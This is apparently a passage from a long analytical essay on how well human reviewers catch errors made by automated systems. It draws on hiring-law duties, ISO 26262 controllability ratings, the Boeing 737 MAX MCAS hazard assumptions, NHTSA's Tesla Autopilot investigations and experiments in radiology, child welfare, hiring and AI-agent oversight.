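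An invented example makes the second premise plausible. Suppose an employer screens 20,000 applicants a year, pays recruiters $40 an hour and would spend $50,000 a year on complying with the duties. Nominal review, at five seconds per application, would cost about $1,100 a year, and real review, at five minutes, would cost about $67,000. If the regulator rejected nominal review, this employer would comply with the duties because that costs less than real review. For an employer with 1,000 applicants, real review would cost about $3,300, which is less than the duties if they still cost $50,000. A well-enforced test might therefore produce careful reviewers mainly where there are few decisions.

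The New York audit supports the third premise, at least for one city department over two years. The fourth premise has the least evidence. The New York figures are consistent with firms arranging their hiring to avoid the law, but also with few firms using such tools. Firms also have other reasons to want real review, since a biased tool can expose them to discrimination claims. Colorado's law explicitly rules out the use of automated technology as a defence to such a claim.

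How much people lose when these laws don't apply depends partly on how well the duties they impose work. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 5% of them ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases. The right to a review then fixes 40 errors, or 4%. A recruiter who caught only 10% of the errors before rejections went out would prevent 100. Bias audits and testing may prevent more harm than appeals, because they can lead a firm to fix or drop a bad tool before it rejects anyone.

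### Proving that review took place

The usual reply to this argument is that the law can define human involvement strictly enough to exclude nominal reviewers. California's three conditions do this by requiring knowledge, authority and actual analysis. A recruiter who approves everything unread fails the last condition. A strict definition challenges the argument's third premise, but it works only if a regulator can find out what reviewers do.

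An inspector can check authority and knowledge fairly easily by reading job descriptions and training records and asking whether anyone has got into trouble for overriding the system. It is much harder to establish whether a recruiter thought about a particular application. Logs can show that a file was open for four minutes, but not that the recruiter was reading it. A low override rate may mean that the recruiter is careless or that the tool is good, and a firm worried about its rate can tell staff to override a few scores at random.

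Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the tool's output would give better evidence. If a recruiter assessed 1,000 applicants this way and then changed 200 assessments to match the tool, the employer could hardly claim that the tool had no influence. However, a tool saves little time if somebody has to assess every applicant without it. Employers could have reviewers do this for a random sample of applicants, which would take less time and still give an inspector something to check.

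Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature gave the office $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Companies must keep records for at least three years. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company usually gets a 60-day cure period to do so before facing a lawsuit, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the law. If the law takes effect on time, the attorney general's first report on lawsuits and cure periods is due in January 2028.

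## Cars and aircraft: hazard classes that assume a human response

Car engineers put numbers on the human response, whereas California's test for human involvement and the other laws that depend on who really decides set no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The engineers' main safety standard, ISO 26262, rates each fault partly by its controllability, meaning how likely the people involved are to avoid harm when it occurs. If enough drivers could cope with a fault, the manufacturer may develop the system to a less demanding level. Aircraft certification also gives credit for pilots' responses, and the hazard classification of one function on the Boeing 737 MAX relied heavily on them.

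### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 dates from 2011 and covers electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Its part on classification, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, applies to the concept phase, before detailed design. Engineers pair each possible malfunction with a driving situation and rate the pair on three scales.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
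|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | About 99% or more of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | About 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than about 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% of operating time | (not used) |

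Exposure is how often the car is in the relevant situation, such as driving on a motorway. Like IEC 62304 for medical software, ISO 26262 leaves the failure rate out of the classification, and the class then determines how rare the failure has to be. Engineers must also ignore any safety mechanisms inside the system they are rating, so the rating takes account of the driver's response but not the system's own backups.

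The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard sets out the combinations in a table, which gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, the manufacturer needs only its ordinary quality management.

### One steering fault at four ratings

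The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used the concept phase of ISO 26262 to derive safety requirements for a generic lane-centring system, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. In a simplified version of that analysis, the system suddenly steers left at motorway speed. The crash could kill someone (severity S3), and the car spends more than a tenth of its operating time on motorways (exposure E4). With those two ratings set, the hazard's classification depends entirely on how likely the driver is to prevent the crash.

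| Controllability | Drivers who avoid harm | Level | Target for random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Under 90% | ASIL D | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | ASIL C | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| C1 | 99% or more | ASIL B | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours (recommended) |
| C0 | Practically all | No ASIL | None |

A change from C3 to C2 therefore allows ten times as many hardware failures, which is reasonable if the rating is right. A system that fails once every 100 million hours, with no driver able to help, causes one harmful event in that time. An ASIL C system that fails once every 10 million hours causes the same number if drivers avoid harm 90% of the time. But if drivers avoid harm only 60% of the time, the ASIL C system causes four times as many harmful events, even though its hardware meets the target.

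Controllability is similar to a catch rate, but the standard does not distinguish among rates below 90%. A fault that 85% of drivers could handle gets the same rating as one that nobody could. On this scale, the hypothetical hospital's careful radiologists, who catch 90% of errors, would just qualify for C2, while those who catch 40% would be rated the same as radiologists who catch none.

A manufacturer can also improve the rating by making the car safer. Installing a steering motor too weak to overpower the driver, for example, lets more drivers hold the car in its lane. The standard rewards that choice, but a list of uses such as Annex III of the AI Act cannot.

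### How engineers justify a rating

The percentages suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that engineers must make many assumptions even with the examples in the standard's annex. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on the website of the electric motor maker Protean Electric, calls controllability the critical factor in determining the level. It finds the standard less clear on how to build the evidence for a chosen rating.

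The annex suggests one test, in which 20 drivers face the fault in a given scenario. If all 20 cope, the manufacturer can use the result to support a C2 rating. But by the statistical bound that Srivastava applies to reviewers, that result shows with 95% confidence only that more than about 86% of drivers would cope, which is below the 90% required for C2. The annex says a test for C1 may not be feasible because it would need so many drivers, so a manufacturer that claims the most credit may have to rely on expert judgement.

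The annex also assumes a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law, though engineers have to consider foreseeable misuse too. This assumption may be close enough for a sudden fault in an ordinary car, because most drivers already have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. It is much harder to justify when a system steers for them.

### The hazard class for MCAS

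The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It followed fixed rules and used no AI, but its hazard class depended on what a human would do when it went wrong, so it is a direct test of credit for human oversight.

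Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had classified the function's hazards. Boeing's categories were minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing rated MCAS activating without cause in normal flight as "major", meaning that the event should be remote and could reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload.

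That rating relied on four assumptions about the crew, which Boeing based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and used for all its models:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming the aircraft.
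- They would follow the emergency procedures they had learned by heart.

The NTSB does not define "immediately" in seconds, but according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, federal guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. A difference of a few seconds in the pilot's response could therefore move the same malfunction from the second-lowest category to the highest.

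Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out this design. The "major" rating it received carried less demanding requirements. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same rating.

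### What the crews faced

The NTSB used the preliminary accident reports to compare the two crashes with the flight before the first crash, when another Lion Air crew safely landed the same aircraft with the same fault.

| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° | Countered several nose-down inputs, then switched off the electric trim and trimmed by hand | Landed |
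| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 inputs over six minutes, but not the last few fully | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Switched off the electric trim after two inputs, then apparently switched it back on | 157 people died |

On all three flights, the bad sensor reading triggered MCAS and also the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also produced alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew got a Master Caution alert as well. The pilots therefore had several apparent problems to diagnose at once, and none of the alerts identified a runaway stabiliser, the problem whose procedure would stop MCAS.

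The Ethiopian crew did find the right switches. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, suggesting that the switches were back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Knowing the procedure evidently did not guarantee that the crew could complete it.

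Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have done. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had no stick shaker or conflicting readings to deal with. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB press release that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

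Boeing argued that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure, according to Koenig and Krisher's Associated Press report, *Safety board*. The first Lion Air crew gives that argument some support, since it eventually used the switches and landed. But its response was a poor match for "immediate" action, because the captain turned the trim back on once to see whether the fault would return, and the crew worked through three checklists.

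Three flights are too few to estimate what share of crews would have recovered, especially as investigators chose them because of the crashes. But they show that the human response was not independent of the failure, because the sensor fault that made a quick response necessary also produced alerts that made one harder. A test that leaves out those alerts will overestimate the catch rate, and only a test that includes them can show by how much.

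The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond promptly. Where pilots might respond differently, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training. Other recommendations called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. None asked the FAA to stop letting manufacturers count on pilots' responses. That would be hard to defend, since pilots do rescue aircraft from many failures.

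### Drivers who supervise Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot relies on its driver all the time, whereas MCAS needed pilots to respond to a rare fault. Autopilot combines cruise control that adapts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla describes it as a Level 2 system on the scale of the engineering society SAE, which means the driver must supervise constantly and take over when it misses something. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases such as Autopilot failing to recognise a lorry while working as designed. Both standards require engineers to consider whether a person can prevent the crash.

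NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports an investigation into how well drivers do this. The agency reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully in use or was unrelated to the crash, or the cause was unclear. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

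For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78%, the driver either didn't steer or steered that late. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time, so passing the car's attention check did not mean that they were paying attention.

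The 82% does not measure how often drivers miss hazards, because drivers who braked in time mostly avoided a crash and so never entered the sample. To estimate how often drivers catch hazards, NHTSA would need to know how many times they stepped in successfully. Its crash data are also incomplete. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports only of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of the crashes rather than simply comparing crash rates between manufacturers.

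A manufacturer's design choices can raise or lower the driver attention that its system relies on. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver engagement with permissive operating capabilities. When a Tesla driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other systems tested paused and then resumed automatically, so drivers could steer without losing the assistance. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

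The detailed part of the review also included 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have turned off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Of these crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds later. Drivers who don't know that the car has stopped steering can hardly correct the steering in time.

### The recall and the investigations that followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about 2.03 million, and sent them a software update. According to Tesla's description, quoted by the trade news site Teslarati, the update adds checks when drivers use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approach traffic controls, and suspends Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to show that they are paying attention.

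NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened a new one into whether the remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, with no reported injuries. It also notes that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers can easily reverse it. Associated Press (2024) reported that investigators could find no difference between the warnings to drivers before and after the update.

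By late January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is excellent coverage for a recall, but it measures how many cars received the update, not whether their drivers pay attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on whether the remedy is adequate.

The agency is also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still needs an attentive driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine incidents, one fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognise that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

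In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, a required step before it can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). Such analyses typically take up to 18 months (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*), so this one could run until September 2027. The problem resembles the one with MCAS, because glare and fog can impair the driver's view as well as the camera's, so the driver may be least able to help when help is most needed.

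### Rating an inattentive driver

A hazard class is meant to predict harm, and a pedestrian is no safer because the driver was at fault. A manufacturer could point out that drivers have a legal duty to pay attention and that Tesla tells them so, which matters for deciding who is to blame. The automation researcher Missy Cummings, quoted by Fortune (2024), argues that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do. Drivers can watch the road while thinking about something else, and she doubts that any monitoring technology can force them to concentrate.

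If every fault were rated for a driver who has stopped paying attention, almost every dangerous fault would become C3, and manufacturers would lose the incentive to make faults easier to handle. It would be better to rate faults for the mix of drivers the system is likely to have.

Suppose 95% of attentive drivers can recover from the steering fault described earlier, but only 50% of inattentive ones can. If everyone is attentive, the fault is C2 and the system needs ASIL C. If a fifth of drivers are inattentive, only 86% of all drivers can recover, and the system needs ASIL D. The requirement changes when about one driver in nine is inattentive. These percentages are invented, but ISO 26262 could handle the problem this way, without a new scale, if the manufacturer knew how attentive its customers were.

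It is difficult to find out how drivers would respond to a fault, as it is for people who review AI advice. Volunteers on a test track expect something to happen. A more realistic test would introduce the fault without warning after an hour of uneventful automated driving, and would include any misleading alerts that the fault produces. Cabin cameras could supply data on ordinary drivers, although they can record where people look more easily than what they are thinking about.

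In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods were probably available by 2019, but the FAA still didn't require manufacturers to use them when certifying functions such as MCAS.

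## Experiments on how many errors human reviewers catch

Boeing and the FAA relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond to a fault. Researchers who study human review of AI can test such assumptions more directly by giving reviewers some cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, without saying which, and counting how often the reviewers reach the right answer. In studies whose published figures allow the calculation, reviewers caught between about 20% and 70% of the errors. These rates are all below the 90% at which ISO 26262 starts to count a driver's response as reducing risk.

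Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where surgery, a biopsy or several years of follow-up can show whether the AI was right. In hiring or lending, it is much harder to show that the AI made a mistake about a particular person.

### Wrong suggestions in medical images

Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check 200 knee MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read all the scans once with an AI's diagnosis and confidence level and once without, in random order, with a 14-day gap between the rounds. Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

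The clinicians made 290 errors when they had the AI's help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right diagnosis without it. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation bias, although a few may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same scan. The 45.5% is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of the AI's, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of the AI's mistakes that the clinicians caught. That share comes from the breakdown of all 8,000 readings.

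| | AI right (90.9% of readings) | AI wrong (9.1% of readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians right with AI | 99% | 67% |

The clinicians caught about two thirds of the AI's errors. On their own, they would have diagnosed 77% of those cases correctly, so the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. Even so, clinicians with AI were more accurate than the AI alone (90.9%) or the clinicians alone.

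Radiologists reading mammograms caught far fewer errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and told them that an AI system was suggesting a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. All three groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct.

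*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 difficult ones alone. A wrong category does not always harm the patient, because it may not change the care that follows.

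In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. A hospital that estimated how often its readers catch the tool's misses by testing them without AI would have overestimated the rate by 32 percentage points.

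The set also included 14 mammograms without cancer that the tool had wrongly marked. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these without AI and 39% with it, so the false marks did not make them more likely to recall healthy women. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since human readers may dismiss false alarms. The study had only 10 readers, and they still failed to clear 61% of the false alarms with AI, so it is weak evidence for changing a product.

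A smaller experiment in Milan found a milder effect, perhaps because the errors were less extreme. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports. They therefore caught at most about two thirds of the errors, since a radiologist who ignored wrong advice could still make a different mistake.

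### Faulty drafts and faulty risk scores

Language models give reviewers a different task, because their output is text that someone could send unchanged. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts. Four drafts contained a factual error or an omission that could harm the patient. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each error adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Medical Economics also reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, although 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

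Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better while handling real cases. The county uses a tool that scores reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, to help hotline staff decide which families to investigate. After launching the tool in August 2016, the county discovered that a glitch had fed wrong inputs into the model, often zeros, so staff had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

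The tool labels the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. When the glitch had produced the label by mistake, staff overrode it and declined to investigate 43% of the time. But they overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, right or wrong, and someone who overrode labels at random at that rate would also catch 34% of the wrong ones. Only part of the 43% therefore reflects an ability to detect errors.

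The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Staff investigated roughly 70% of the reports that should have had the mandatory label, and that share hardly changed with the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen the right families to investigate. After visits, investigators accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

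The corrected score is only the model's estimate of risk. Staff were also supposed to consider things such as what the caller had told them, so a decision that went against the corrected score was not necessarily a mistake.

| Study | Reviewers | AI's error | Catch rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI experiment | 40 clinicians | Wrong diagnosis | 67% | 77% right on the same scans without AI |
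| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Wrong category | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | About 80% right when the AI was right |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | Unmarked cancer | 39% | 71% without AI |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | False alarm | 39% | 21% without AI |
| Patient messages, from epocrates | 20 doctors | Faulty draft | 25% to 35% | None |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff | Wrong mandatory label | 43% | Staff overrode 34% of all such labels |
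| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff | Score too low on a high-risk report | About 70% | About the same when the score was right |

In the hypothetical comparison between a hospital scan tool and a chatbot, the scan tool did less total harm only if radiologists caught more than 50% of its errors. The catch rates in the table range from below 50% to above it.

### Hiring, lending and AI agents

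The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, but a catch rate can't be calculated from its results. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between paired applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a person they chose had performed.

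About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also shifted choices against Italians. Participants followed the two AIs about equally often, so the warning does not seem to have made them more careful.

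Participants often rejected advice from either AI. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Yet the AI's bias still affected their choices. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are removing a system's bias, since they may be overriding the wrong recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants partly used their discretion to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred.

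The experiment doesn't show what share of errors recruiters catch, because the bias appears only in averages and no single choice of a particular man over a particular woman can be called an error. An employer could approximate this share by planting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and counting how often recruiters correct a difference in the AI's scores. The lack of a figure matters because the laws of New York City, California and Colorado all take the recruiter's role into account to some extent.

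People also miss errors when they review the work of AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which people missed small but important errors when they read the standard log of its steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

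Counts from real work with agents are hard to interpret. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that ran three laboratory experiments with a human colleague. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under a lead agent. The human would not necessarily have missed the rest, because another agent may have found them first. The lead agent caught 41% to 48% of all the errors, many of them its own. The counts presumably leave out errors that nobody noticed.

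*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial with more encouraging results for language models. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. According to the paper, cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed and can't be used to calculate the share they caught.

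None of these studies covers policing, border control or welfare benefits, although the EU AI Act lists uses in all three areas. The only reviewer of a general chatbot's answers is usually the person who asked the question, and these studies don't show how many errors that person catches.

### Results compared with practice without AI

A system can have a low catch rate and still do no more harm than the practice it replaces. The best evidence for this is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, radiologists read mammograms with the help of AI, which sorted them by risk and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026), who reported the full results in *The Lancet*, found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. The share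 of cancers missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The benefit to patients is less certain than these figures suggest. Earlier detection does not help a woman whose cancer would never have harmed her, so a better measure is the number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, overstates the result by calling the decrease significant.

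The Swedish result is compatible with the sharp drop that Taib and colleagues found, because the AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases they chose for their test set. In ordinary use, AI is right much more often, and correct advice also changes what people do. In the knee experiment, the AI corrected 833 diagnoses and misled clinicians on 132. If clinicians had reacted to right and wrong advice in the same way throughout, the AI would have had to be wrong on more than half of the scans to lower their accuracy.

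*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which child-welfare teams decided which reported families to investigate. For some families, the team could consult a risk score based on past records. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. They investigated about as many families as before, but hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children concerned. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills infer from notes of the teams' discussions that the score drew attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family. They also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this estimate depends on statistical modelling because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided.

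A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Compared with that second baseline, combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. The choice of baseline therefore matters, because a hospital could truthfully report that AI improved its radiologists' results even if the AI would have done better without them.

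Reviewers can also reject good advice. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on a screening study of 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed suspicious mammograms before deciding whom to recall. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women they recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a single radiologist. The radiologists may have dismissed the AI too readily, but it would take longer follow-up to know how many cancers they missed that way. Radiologists who distrust an AI may catch more of its false alarms but lose much of the benefit of using it.

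### What raises or lowers the catch rate

The most plausible reason the Allegheny staff did well is that they had independent information. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, so they often had the correct facts when the glitch had put a zero into the model. The tool showed them only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the glitch, but might instead have led staff to trust the display and stop checking the original records. A radiologist looks at the same image as the AI and so has less to check the AI's prediction against. In another experiment with professional radiologists, extra information about the patient's context improved their average performance, while AI predictions did not. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, and gave the AI's prediction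 too little weight.

Explanations seem to help less than the FDA assumes in its rules on clinical software. The Radiological Society of North America describes an experiment that compared local explanations, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output, with global ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations made them trust the AI faster whether it was right or wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify.

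Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI advice. In the knee experiment, wrong advice misled sports medicine specialists on 1.6 scans each, trainees on 3.1 and clinicians without that training on 4.5. The less experienced groups also gained the most from correct advice, so employers have a reason to give AI to the people it is most likely to mislead. Clinicians were also bad at noticing when the AI misled them, and all 20 whom the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that it had.

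These experiments were too short to show whether people lose skill when they rely on AI for years. The Allegheny staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work with the score would do as well. Budzyń and colleagues found some evidence of lost skill in a 2025 observational study of colonoscopies at Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain part of that drop.

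Time matters partly because AI changes how long people spend on each case. Clinicians in the knee experiment averaged 14.0 seconds per scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it. Those without specialist training cut their time almost in half, while the specialists barely changed theirs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice. None of the experiments in the table varied the volume of work separately, so they can't show how much the catch rate falls between a reviewer's first case of the day and the two-hundredth.

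Laboratory experiments probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because errors are rarer in practice. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss abnormalities more often when they are rarer. He said that about 0.4% of people screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease. If an AI tool missed a tenth of those cancers, a reader would see one missed cancer in every 2,500 mammograms, whereas the NHS readers saw 14 in 60. On the other hand, reviewers may be more attentive with real patients than in an experiment, where volunteers know that no patient will suffer if they are careless.

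Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they notice. In Allegheny, staff had to persuade a supervisor before they could close a mandatory case, but they still closed about a third of these cases. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the recruiters and lenders, who saw it as their job to represent their employer. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, so more authority alone would not have made them catch more discrimination. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

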